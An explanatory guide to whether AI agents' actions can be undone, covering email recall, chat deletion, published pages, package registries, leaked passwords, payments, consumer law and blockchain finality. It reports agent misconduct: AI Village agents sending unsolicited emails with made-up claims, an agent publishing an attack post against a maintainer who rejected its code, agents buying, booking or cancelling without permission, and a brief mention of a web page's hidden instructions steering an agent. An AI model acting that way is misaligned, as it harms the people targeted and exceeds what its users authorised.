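The protocol has no command for withdrawing a message after the third step. Deleting the copy in the Sent folder removes only the sender's own record. If the recipient's server is down, the message waits in a queue on the sender's side, sometimes for days, where an administrator can still delete it.

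The "undo send" button is consistent with this because it works before the first step. Gmail holds each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and the button cancels sending during that time. Outlook.com offers the same option for as long as the user chooses. The mail website or app adds the delay, so an agent that sends through a programming interface normally doesn't get one.

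### Recall inside one organisation

Outlook has a recall command, but Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email in Outlook* says it works only when the sender and recipient are in the same organisation and both use Microsoft's mail service. In that case, a single company's systems hold both mailboxes, so software with access to both can delete the message from the recipient's. Messages sent to the internet "will never be recalled", according to the Outlook help site Slipstick.

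Outlook's message recall used to fail once the recipient had opened the message. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the current version also deletes messages that people have already read, unless an administrator turns this off. Outlook's dialog box still describes recall as limited to unread messages, which Microsoft acknowledges is out of date. The system keeps trying to recall a message for up to 24 hours. Whether it can delete a particular copy depends on how that copy reached its current location.

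| Copy of the message | After a successful recall |
|---|---|
| In the recipient's mailbox, read or unread | Deleted |
| Forwarded automatically to another mailbox in the organisation | Can be deleted |
| Forwarded by hand, or by a rule the recipient set up in the inbox | Stays |
| Forwarded automatically outside the organisation | Stays |
| In a mailbox under a legal hold | Still turns up in legal searches |

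An agent could easily misread the result of a recall. Administrators can look up a recall in the message trace, a log of mail traffic, but the status there is "Failed" whether or not the recall worked. The system discards each recall request after processing it, and the log counts any discarded message as failed. The actual result is in a detail field that takes a second query. An agent that ran only the first query might tell its user that a confidential email was still in 40 inboxes when it had been removed from all of them.

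### Deletion windows in chat services

Chat services can do more than email to take back a sent message because one company usually writes both the sender's and the recipient's software. The limits below come from Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*, Signal's *Delete for everyone*, Wire's *Delete a message* and the consumer organisation Which? for WhatsApp.

| Service | Time allowed for deleting on both sides | What can remain |
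|---|---|---|
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A notice that the sender unsent a message; the message itself on older Apple software |
| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp | About two days | A notice that the sender deleted a message |
| Wire | No limit stated | A delete icon; the message itself on any device that is offline |

Signal calls its message deletion a "best effort". When WhatsApp launched its deletion feature, its help text warned that recipients might see a message before it was deleted or if the deletion failed, and that the sender would not be told of a failure (MacRumors, 2017). WhatsApp gave senders seven minutes to delete a message in 2017, and has given them a little over two days since 2022. The extra time helps when a message goes to the wrong group overnight, but it helps less in the daytime, when most people read a message within minutes.

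Workplace services often let the customer decide whether sent messages can be taken back. On Slack, administrators decide whether members may delete their own messages and can set the workspace to keep a log of deletions and edits.

### What deletion leaves behind

A phone shows the first lines of a message on its lock screen, so someone may read them before the message is deleted. Recipients can also take screenshots, and their phones may have backed up the conversation.

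Software reads messages too. Suppose a shop's agent emails a packaging supplier and orders 5,000 boxes instead of 500. Within a minute, the supplier's system reads the order, reserves the stock and books a lorry. Even if the shop could delete the email from the supplier's mailbox, the lorry would still come. The shop has to cancel the order separately, and the supplier can refuse or charge for the cancellation. As more companies let agents answer their email, more messages will have consequences before any person reads them.

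Agents can also misjudge where the copies are. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes an agent that tried to keep a piece of information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program and didn't properly check that the information was gone. Disabling a mail program normally leaves every message on the server and doesn't affect the other party's copy.

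### What a correction can do

A correction compensates for a message without erasing it. The shop's team would email the 600 customers to say that their orders still stand. This works for customers who read the second email before acting on the first. Some will already have bought the item elsewhere or asked their bank for the money back, and the shop has to deal with those cases one at a time.

The team also needs to know which 600 customers got the notice. If the mail program kept no record, the shop would have to write to all 5,000, and 4,400 people would get an email about a cancellation they had never heard of.

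Editing a chat message is also a correction, although it looks like a restoration. iPhone users can edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes of sending it, but anyone in the conversation can tap "Edited" to read the earlier versions (Apple, *How to edit messages on your iPhone*). On older software, the edit arrives as a second message that starts with "Edited to", and the original remains.

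### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives several AI agents a computer each, a shared chat and a Google account. In the week of Christmas 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. On 25 December, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post.

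*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from transcripts that the project publishes. The agent found Pike's address at 18:37 UTC and sent the email at 18:43. In those six minutes, its working session ended three times with the email still unsent. Anyone who had looked at the draft could have deleted it without trace, but nobody was reviewing the agents' mail. After sending, the agent checked that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice, which includes the Undo button, and that the Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59.

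Pike was one of many recipients. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails that week and had one confirmed warm reply. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop." A model wrote this account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, so its exact counts are less reliable than Willison's log of the Pike email.

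Nobody took back any of the emails. Instead, the project changed the agents' instructions so that from 26 December they could not email anyone who had not contacted them first. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the time the emails had wasted was "pretty minimal", which is probably right for each recipient. But the usual remedy, a follow-up email to apologise, was also unavailable because it would have been another unsolicited email from a machine.

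The agents had done something similar before, when they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, most contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably never reached anyone.

### Copies of a published page

A website's owner can delete a page in seconds, and anyone who follows a link to it then gets an error. But other people's computers may have copied the page while it was up.

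- Search engines keep their own record of a page until they next visit it. Google stopped offering full cached copies in 2024, but an excerpt can stay in the results for days or weeks. A site's owner can ask Google to hide a page sooner.
- Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, save pages on their own schedule and whenever a visitor asks them to. An owner can ask an archive to remove a copy, and the archive decides.
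- Subscribers may have received the full text through a feed or newsletter.
- Developers may have copied a code repository, either to their own computers (a clone) or to their own accounts on the same site (a fork).

AI companies also collect web pages in bulk to train models, and a deleted page can remain in those collections for years. Nobody can list all of these copies, so the owner can't know when the last one has been deleted. A page that three people saw in ten minutes may well have left no copy, but one that reached the front page of a news site has left many.

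### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. The agent then looked through his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes long parts of the post.

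The agent's next post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes the first one as "a permanent public record". The agent had also linked to its attack in the GitHub discussion, but it got the address wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. GitHub usually emails new comments to everyone following a discussion, so the deleted comment may survive in some inboxes.

The agent soon published an apology. Sources disagree on whether the attack was taken down. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that someone had removed the post, though it was unclear who. In his later account, Shambaugh treats the post as still up after the apology and takes this as a sign that no person was supervising the agent. The Register's reporter may have followed a broken link, or the post may have disappeared only for a while. Even if the post was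 removed, its text remained public, as The Register found that anyone could still open the commit containing it on GitHub, along with the agent's comment linking to the post.

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply. In his second post he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his reply or the full discussion. In his third he wrote that the reply had worked "for now". A correction reaches only the people who come across it, and his also spread the accusations further by quoting them. He doubts that most targets would have the time and technical knowledge that let him answer quickly.

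An article about the case on the website Ars Technica became a second publication to undo, because it contained quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. The site later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh guesses that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and invented plausible quotes instead. If so, the tool summarising the dispute couldn't read his correction.

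Ars Technica took down *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, but Shambaugh could still link to an archived copy, and the full text is also on a personal website. In the retraction notice, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the site wrote that the article "did not meet our standards." Shambaugh asked the editors to restore the text and state what was wrong with it. Some readers had taken the notice to mean that the facts of the wider story were wrong, when the problem was the site's own coverage.

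He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted the record to survive, with the original post labelled rather than removed. Someone whose home address or medical history had appeared in the post would probably have wanted it deleted.

The agent may not have acted on its own. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering or reviewing the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that an operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Copies of the post spread in the same way whoever wrote it.

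### Withdrawing a software package

Developers share code through package registries, which are public collections of software that other programs download automatically. The registries have strict rules on withdrawing packages because so many programs depend on them. In 2016 a developer removed a tiny package called `left-pad` from npm, the registry for JavaScript, and software projects around the world stopped building until npm put it back.

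npm now allows an owner to "unpublish" a new package in its first 72 hours, provided no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. An owner who doesn't qualify can mark the package as deprecated, which displays a warning to anyone who installs it. PyPI, the registry for Python, lets owners "yank" a release or delete it.

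| Action | Can people still install the release? | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecate on npm | Yes, with a warning | Yes |
| Unpublish from npm | No | No, and nobody can ever reuse that version number |
| Yank on PyPI | Only by asking for that exact version | Yes |
| Delete from PyPI | No | No, and nobody can reuse the file names |

If an agent releases version 2.4.0 of a Python library with a bug that rounds prices wrongly, yanking the release is better than deleting it. New users get an older version or the repaired 2.4.1, while a company that has tested its software with exactly 2.4.0 can keep installing it. The owner can also undo the yank.

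If the agent had packed a file of customer records into 2.4.0, yanking the release would not hide the records, because anyone could still download it by its version number. Deleting the release would stop new downloads from PyPI, but copies would remain on every computer that had already installed it and on mirrors, which are servers that keep their own copies of the registry. If the agent then tried to upload a clean file under the same name, PyPI would refuse it.

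### A password in a public repository

If an agent pushes a settings file containing the password to a shop's customer database to a public GitHub repository, a stranger may have the password within a minute, because security companies and thieves run programs that watch for new commits. GitHub blocks pushes that contain keys in formats it recognises, but an ordinary password looks like any other text.

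The user notices at 14:10 and asks the agent to clean up. Most of the obvious steps go after the copies.

| Step | What it removes | Where the password remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file in a new commit | The file in the latest version | The previous commit, a click or two away |
| Rewrite the history and push it again | The commit from the branch | Clones, forks, archives, old pull requests, and the commit itself for anyone who has its ID |
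| Ask GitHub to purge the old commit | GitHub's own leftover copies | Clones, other people's forks, archives |
| Delete the repository | The owner's repository on GitHub | Clones, other people's forks, archives |
| Change the password | Nothing | Everywhere, but it no longer opens the database |

Archived copies are easy to download. *December 2025* (Willison, 2025) presents a tool that takes a repository's address and downloads a copy from Software Heritage, which archives public source code. If Software Heritage archived the repository between the push and the clean-up, its copy would include the password.

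Changing the password should come first because it is the only step in the table that works without reaching any of the copies. A leaked password does harm only as long as the database accepts it, and the shop controls the database. Rewriting the history afterward is mostly cleanup. When the password changes, the user has to put the new one into the shop's own software at the same moment, or the shop will lock itself out of the database.

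Changing a leaked password protects the database only from that moment on. If the user changes it at 14:20, a thief may have had up to 20 minutes with the old one, enough time to copy the whole customer table or create a second account that keeps working after the change. The user has to check the database's access log and its list of accounts. If logging was off, she may never learn whether anyone got in.

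Leaked personal data can't be replaced the way a leaked password can. Suppose the agent had pushed a spreadsheet with 3,000 customers' names, home addresses and dates of birth. The shop can delete its copies, ask GitHub and the archives to remove theirs, and warn the customers to watch for fraud. In the EU it generally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. None of these steps makes the data useless to someone who already has it, because the shop can't change a customer's date of birth.

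Some personal data can be changed, but the person concerned has to do the work. The AI Village agent got Rob Pike's email address from the public history of the Go project, because Git records an author's address in every commit. Pike could open a new mailbox and tell everyone he knows, but the old address would still be in the project's history and in every clone of it.

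## Can a payment or purchase made by an agent be reversed?

Returning the money undoes a payment, unlike the disclosure of a customer's date of birth, which a stranger can't be made to forget. Whether the money comes back depends on the payment system, how much time has passed and whose mistake it was.

People use "refund" for three things. Cancelling stops a payment before settlement, when the money moves between banks. Reversing by right means taking the money back later under a law or a payment system's rules, even if the recipient objects. If neither is possible, the payer can only ask the recipient to return the money, and the recipient can refuse. Cancelling comes closest to undoing the payment exactly. After settlement, the money returns as a second payment and the statement shows both, like the accountants' corrections that Gray described.

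### Cards, bank transfers and instant payments

A card purchase goes through three stages.

1. The shop asks the customer's bank to approve the amount. The bank agrees and sets that much of her balance or credit limit aside. This is the authorisation.
2. The shop "captures" the payment, which means that it claims the approved amount. Some shops do this immediately, and others wait until they ship the order.
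3. The banks settle through the card network, usually within a few days.

A shop can void a payment before submitting it for settlement, which removes the pending charge from the customer's account. The customer can't void it herself, so if she notices the mistake at midnight, it may be too late by the time the shop opens at nine.

After settlement, the shop can still send a refund. If it refuses, the customer can ask her bank for a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back through the card network. The shop can contest this with evidence, and the network rules on the case if the two banks can't agree. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for a dispute. The customer needs a recognised reason, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or a promised refund that the shop didn't pay, and an agent's misunderstanding of her instructions is not one.

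ACH, the US system behind most wages and bill payments, moves money between bank accounts in batches. A bank may be able to pull a payment before its batch leaves. After that, the rules of Nacha, the body that governs ACH, allow a reversal within five banking days of settlement, but only for certain errors, such as a wrong amount, a wrong recipient or a duplicate. Duplicates can happen when an agent restarts halfway through a job. A company whose agent paid $4,000 on a $400 invoice could use this procedure, but not one whose agent paid the correct amount to the correct roofer for a roof the company didn't want. A reversal withdraws money from the recipient's account, so it can fail if the recipient has already spent the money.

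A payment through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, cannot be reversed once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or notifies it of the payment, whichever happens first. The sender's bank can then ask for the money back, but the receiving bank will rarely take it out of its customer's account without the customer's consent.

The two US instant payment systems, FedNow and RTP, work much the same way for small payments. The Federal Reserve runs FedNow, and RTP belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. Both deliver money within seconds at any hour, and neither lets the sender revoke a completed payment. The sender's bank can only request its return.

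Banks in the euro area have to deliver instant euro transfers within ten seconds. Since October 2025 they have also had to compare the name the payer entered with the name on the account, and warn of a mismatch before the payer confirms. A payer who ignores a correct warning generally can't hold the bank responsible, so an agent that ignores it gives up its user's best protection. If the payer makes a mistake, such as entering the wrong account number, the bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient normally has to agree.

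| System | Time to cancel | When the payment is final | Remedy after settlement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Until the shop's claim goes to settlement, often the same day | In practice, when the dispute period ends, typically after about 120 days | Refund or chargeback | The shop for a refund; the banks and the card network for a chargeback |
| ACH | Until the batch leaves, often a few hours | For a sender's error, five banking days after settlement | Reversal for listed errors | The sender and its bank, if the money is still in the account |
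| Fedwire | Almost none | When the receiving bank gets the credit or the notice | A request | The receiving bank, usually with the recipient's consent |
| FedNow and RTP | None | Within seconds | A request | The receiving bank, usually with the recipient's consent |
| Euro instant transfer | None once the payer confirms | Within ten seconds | A request, for the payer's own mistake | The recipient |

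Blockchain payments have no bank to ask, and their finality works differently.

### A 400-dollar ticket after a minute, a day and a month

Suppose a user in April asks her agent to book a flight to a wedding on 12 June, and it books one for 12 July. The agent buys the $400 non-refundable ticket directly from a US airline with her credit card, which has $700 of credit left.

For bookings made at least a week before departure, a US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to let customers either hold a fare for 24 hours without paying or cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Most airlines offer the cancellation, which also covers non-refundable tickets.

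| When she notices | State of the payment | What she can undo | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one minute | Authorised, not settled | The whole purchase | The use of $400 of credit until the hold lapses |
| After 23 hours | Pending or just settled | The whole purchase | The same, while she waits for the refund |
| After 25 hours | Pending or just settled | Whatever the airline's fare rules allow | Up to $400 |
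| After one month | Settled, and probably on her statement | Whatever the airline's fare rules allow | Up to $400, plus any rise in the June fare |

Even an immediate cancellation can leave a hold on the card. With $400 on hold, she has $300 of credit left, which is too little to buy the correct ticket at the same price. She would have to use another card or wait a few days, during which the fare may go up.

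After 25 hours, her right to cancel has ended, though the bank may not have settled the payment yet. By May the June flight might cost $520. If the airline gives her nothing for the July ticket, she pays $920 for a trip that should have cost $400. She could still file a card dispute after a month, well within the deadline, but she would probably lose because the airline sold exactly the ticket that the agent ordered. If the airline cancelled the July flight, it would owe her a refund even on a non-refundable ticket.

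If the agent had bought a $400 concert ticket for the wrong night, the 24-hour cancellation rule for flights would not have applied. Even a minute later, the user could only have asked the seller to void the sale. Both purchases use the same card and payment system, so the difference comes entirely from the law covering each purchase.

### Purchases that went wrong

Good records of agents' mistaken purchases are scarce, partly because agents haven't been buying things for long. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) in April that there had "probably been as many press releases" about shopping by agents as there had been transactions.

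In an early case from February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him to confirm.

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects reports that the agent sold by the startup Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query, made restaurant bookings without permission and ran up a $200 no-show fee. This is a minor outlet relaying users' complaints, so the details deserve some caution. If the flight report is right, undoing the cancellation would have meant buying a new ticket at that day's price, provided the flight still had seats.

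In *ChatGPT Business*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes 296 charges for extra credits in six days. OpenAI's support staff linked the charges to automated activity. The customer asked for a full refund and still had no decision 19 days later. The post gives only the customer's side.

### Is your own agent's mistake "unauthorised"?

US law gives consumers strong protection against unauthorised payments. A customer who reports the problem properly typically loses at most $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card or other electronic transfer, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Regulation E sets the limit for debit cards and other electronic transfers. *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, a Bits about Money essay on the regulation's history, explains that Congress treated fraud as an error as serious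 as a bank inventing a transaction, so the bank has to correct it at its own cost.

The answer therefore depends on whether the transfer was "unauthorised". Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, somebody other than the consumer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that an access device can be a card, a PIN or any other means of starting a transfer, so a bank password would count.

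A user whose agent sends $900 to the wrong dentist has trouble showing that the transfer was unauthorised under this definition. If a court treats the agent as a tool, like a web browser, she made the transfer herself. If it treats the company running the agent as another person, she gave that company her password. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, also concludes that the transfer is presumed authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. She can limit future losses by telling the bank that the agent's access has ended, but disconnecting it in the agent's own settings may not count as telling the bank.

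Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm that advises banks, warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. A customer's argument that an agent's mistake is an "incorrect" transfer seems weak, because the bank sent the amount it was told to send to the account it was given. But the question is still open, and the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, accepts that it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments.

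According to the CFPB, a transfer is unauthorised if it is made with login details that a thief stole or obtained by deception. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised when a thief hides instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them. The thief never held the password, and the agent that held it had the customer's permission.

Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, lists cheques and wire transfers among the regulation's exceptions. A company whose agent wires money to the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract with the bank and the supplier's goodwill.

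Regulation Z's test for unauthorised credit card use includes whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for her, even if she privately told that person otherwise. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The CFPB commentary on the regulation leaves the question to state or other law.

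Regulation Z also lets a customer dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She doesn't have to contact the shop first, according to the CFPB, but her written notice must reach the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). She has a good case if the agent orders red shoes and the shop sends blue ones. But if the agent orders the wrong color and the shop sends what it ordered, refusing the parcel probably won't help, because the examples in the regulation's commentary concern sellers who broke the agreement.

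### Banks' new terms

Several large US banks have recently tried to settle the matter by contract. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, lets the bank treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers solely responsible for a human delegate's transactions, including ones they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this.

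That last condition matters because a bank can't use its terms to take away rights under Regulation E. If a thief empties the account, the customer keeps her protection whatever she agreed to. The new terms probably matter most for an agent's mistakes, where the regulation gives her little protection anyway. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly holding customers liable.

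Other banks restrict agents. Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable, and believes a person should approve money leaving an account. The banks also have another motive. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

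### Mistakes made while dealing with a machine

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older US law that every state except New York has adopted, lets buyers cancel some mistaken automated purchases, but it was written for people who type the wrong thing. Section 10 applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", which includes an ordinary online checkout. The buyer can cancel the purchase if the checkout gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also tell the seller promptly after learning of the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

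If a buyer types 100 tickets instead of 10 and the site charges her without showing a confirmation page, she can get out of the deal. If her own agent types 100, section 10 is a poor fit, because it covers errors made by the individual. The official comment treats a program's error as a system error, which usually falls under the general law of mistake. Most sites also show a confirmation page, which is normally enough to defeat the claim, even if only the agent that made the error read it.

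Under the general law of mistake, when only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer has the best chance of getting out of the contract if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. In the earlier example, the packaging supplier received an order for 5,000 boxes instead of 500. If the shop had ordered 500 every month for three years, it could reasonably argue that the supplier should have checked, but a first-time customer would have a much weaker argument. Under another section of the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it, so the lack of human involvement doesn't by itself release the buyer.

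### Withdrawal rights in the EU

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers who buy goods online can withdraw within 14 days of receiving them without giving a reason, so they often don't have to argue about whose mistake the purchase was. The seller then has 14 days to refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though it can wait until the goods are on their way back. The buyer usually pays the return postage. For most services, the 14-day withdrawal period starts when the buyer signs the contract.

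This would have let the buyer return the red shoes for the cost of postage. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to offer a withdrawal function on their websites, so an agent could probably return a purchase about as easily as it made one.

The right excludes many of the things people ask agents to book, including hotel rooms, car hire and concerts on a fixed date. It also excludes goods made to order, and passenger transport has separate rules. The right would therefore not help the user with the $400 ticket, whether she had bought a flight or a concert seat.

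OpenAI's terms for the EU include a 14-day right to cancel a paid purchase for a partial refund based on the time used, according to ConductAtlas' *14-Day Cooling-Off Period and Refund Right*. This right covers what a customer buys from OpenAI, such as a subscription. To undo an agent's purchase of shoes from a shop, the customer has to withdraw from the contract with the shop.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would cover consumer contracts concluded by AI agents. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for fighting chargebacks, the act would require user controls and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

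### How agent payment schemes record consent

A dispute about an agent's purchase usually comes down to what the user allowed, and companies now have several schemes for recording that.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. In the original design, an "intent mandate" describes what the user wants, such as running shoes for under $120. If the user is present at checkout, she signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact shoes and the price. If she is away, the agent can buy with only the intent mandate. The bank and the card network also receive a record showing that an agent took part.

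The two kinds of purchase leave different evidence. A signed cart makes it hard for the user to deny that she approved those particular shoes, while a signed intent shows only that she wanted running shoes for under $120. If the agent has only a signed intent and buys a pair in the wrong width, she and the shop can both cite that intent in a dispute.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a harder case, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's maker has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects them, because the shop may have relied on a general permission that the user gave weeks earlier. Luitel wants the limits for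 each task to be attached to the purchase so that the other companies can check them before every step.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require many such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for their users. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a conference discussion of the same problem at banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

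The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, relies more on limiting the payment. The shop receives a token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a set time. This prevents a $400 purchase from becoming a $4,000 one, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong $400 item. The shop remains the seller, so it handles returns, refunds and chargebacks as it would for any other order.

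Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens for agents, which let a bank distinguish an agent's purchases from its owner's. Visa launched a service in April that registers and verifies agents, according to the payment company Worldpay (2026), which still considers liability unsettled. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules add duties for companies that run agents but no separate dispute rules. A customer with a complaint about her own agent therefore has to use one of the existing reasons for a chargeback.

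Better records may make it harder for a customer to win a chargeback. In November Shopify, which provides software for online shops, began giving merchants more evidence to use against chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). A shop that can show that the customer's own agent placed the order has a good answer to a claim of fraud.

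Some agents bypass these schemes by typing in a card number. JPMorgan Chase blocks such purchases, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Stripe makes purchases with a single-use virtual card. This limits what an agent or a thief can do with the number later, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

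American Express has gone furthest towards accepting the loss. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it the customer's authenticated purchase intent, so an agent that types a card number into a checkout page would not qualify. The protection was promised for the future, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) described the specifications for registering agents as still under development. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only card company offering such protection. For everyone else, its advice includes giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance, which caps the loss.

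## Is a confirmed blockchain transaction ever reversed?

When an agent pays the wrong person by card or bank transfer, the card company or bank can ask for the money back. Most cryptocurrencies have no such company. They run on a blockchain, a ledger kept by thousands of computers called nodes. Each node has a full copy, and together they add new transactions in batches called blocks. Coins belong to an address on the ledger, and whoever has that address's private key, a long secret number, can spend them. A transaction is a message, signed with the key, that moves coins from one address to another. An agent with a "wallet" can use such a key.

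A transaction is confirmed when a block includes it, and each later block adds another confirmation. It is final when the network's rules no longer allow it to be reversed. Bitcoin transactions never become completely final, but each confirmation makes a reversal less likely.

### Bitcoin's odds

A sender with enough computing power can reverse a confirmed Bitcoin payment. Miners create Bitcoin's blocks by competing to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing, and each block refers to the one before it. If two versions of the chain exist, nodes follow the one with more work in it. The sender can therefore pay a merchant, secretly build another chain in which the same coins go back to her, and publish it after the goods have shipped. If her chain has more work in it, nodes switch to it, and the merchant no longer has the coins.

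In *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that proposed the currency, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker could catch up with the honest miners' chain and reverse a transaction. If honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and the attacker finds it with probability *q*, an attacker with less than half of the computing power who is *z* blocks behind catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ. With 10% of the computing power, *q*/*p* is 1/9, so the chance of catching up from six blocks behind is (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 531,000.

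A merchant who waits for six blocks can't assume that the attacker is six behind, because the attacker has been working in secret all along. Nakamoto treats the number of blocks she has found, *k*, as a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *z*(*q*/*p*). He then weighs each possible value of *k* by the chance of catching up from there:

P = 1 − Σₖ₌₀ᶻ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k))

An attacker with 10% of the network's computing power has roughly a 1 in 4,100 chance of reversing a payment to a merchant who waits for six blocks.

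*Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* (Rosenfeld, 2012) found that Nakamoto's estimate is too low. Nakamoto assumed that honest miners take the average time to find their blocks, but they sometimes take longer, which gives the attacker more time. Rosenfeld's more exact model gives 0.059%, or about 1 in 1,700.

| Attacker's share of computing power | 1 confirmation | 3 confirmations | 6 confirmations | 10 confirmations |
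|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.7% | 0.059% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 40% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 60% | 32.6% | 15.6% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The usual advice for Bitcoin is to wait for six confirmations, which takes about an hour. This assumes that no attacker has more than 10% of the network's computing power and that a risk of reversal below 0.1% is acceptable. Rosenfeld calls both figures arbitrary.

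None of this helps a user whose agent has paid the wrong address. She has no mining computers, so her *q* is zero and she has no chance of taking the payment back. Nakamoto intended payments to be impractical to reverse, arguing that this would protect sellers from fraud and that escrow could protect buyers.

### Ethereum's explicit finality

In 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced mining with validators, who lock up some of its currency, ether, as a deposit and vote on which blocks to keep. According to Edgington, who coordinates work on faster finality at the Ethereum Foundation, a block becomes final after two rounds of voting in which at least two-thirds of the deposited ether backs the same chain. Each round has 32 slots of 12 seconds, so finality takes at least 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. The average for a transaction is 960 seconds, or 16 minutes, because it also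 has to wait for the current round to end.

Attackers would need more than a third of the deposits to finalise a conflicting history, and would lose at least a third of all deposited ether, which Edgington put at almost 13 million.

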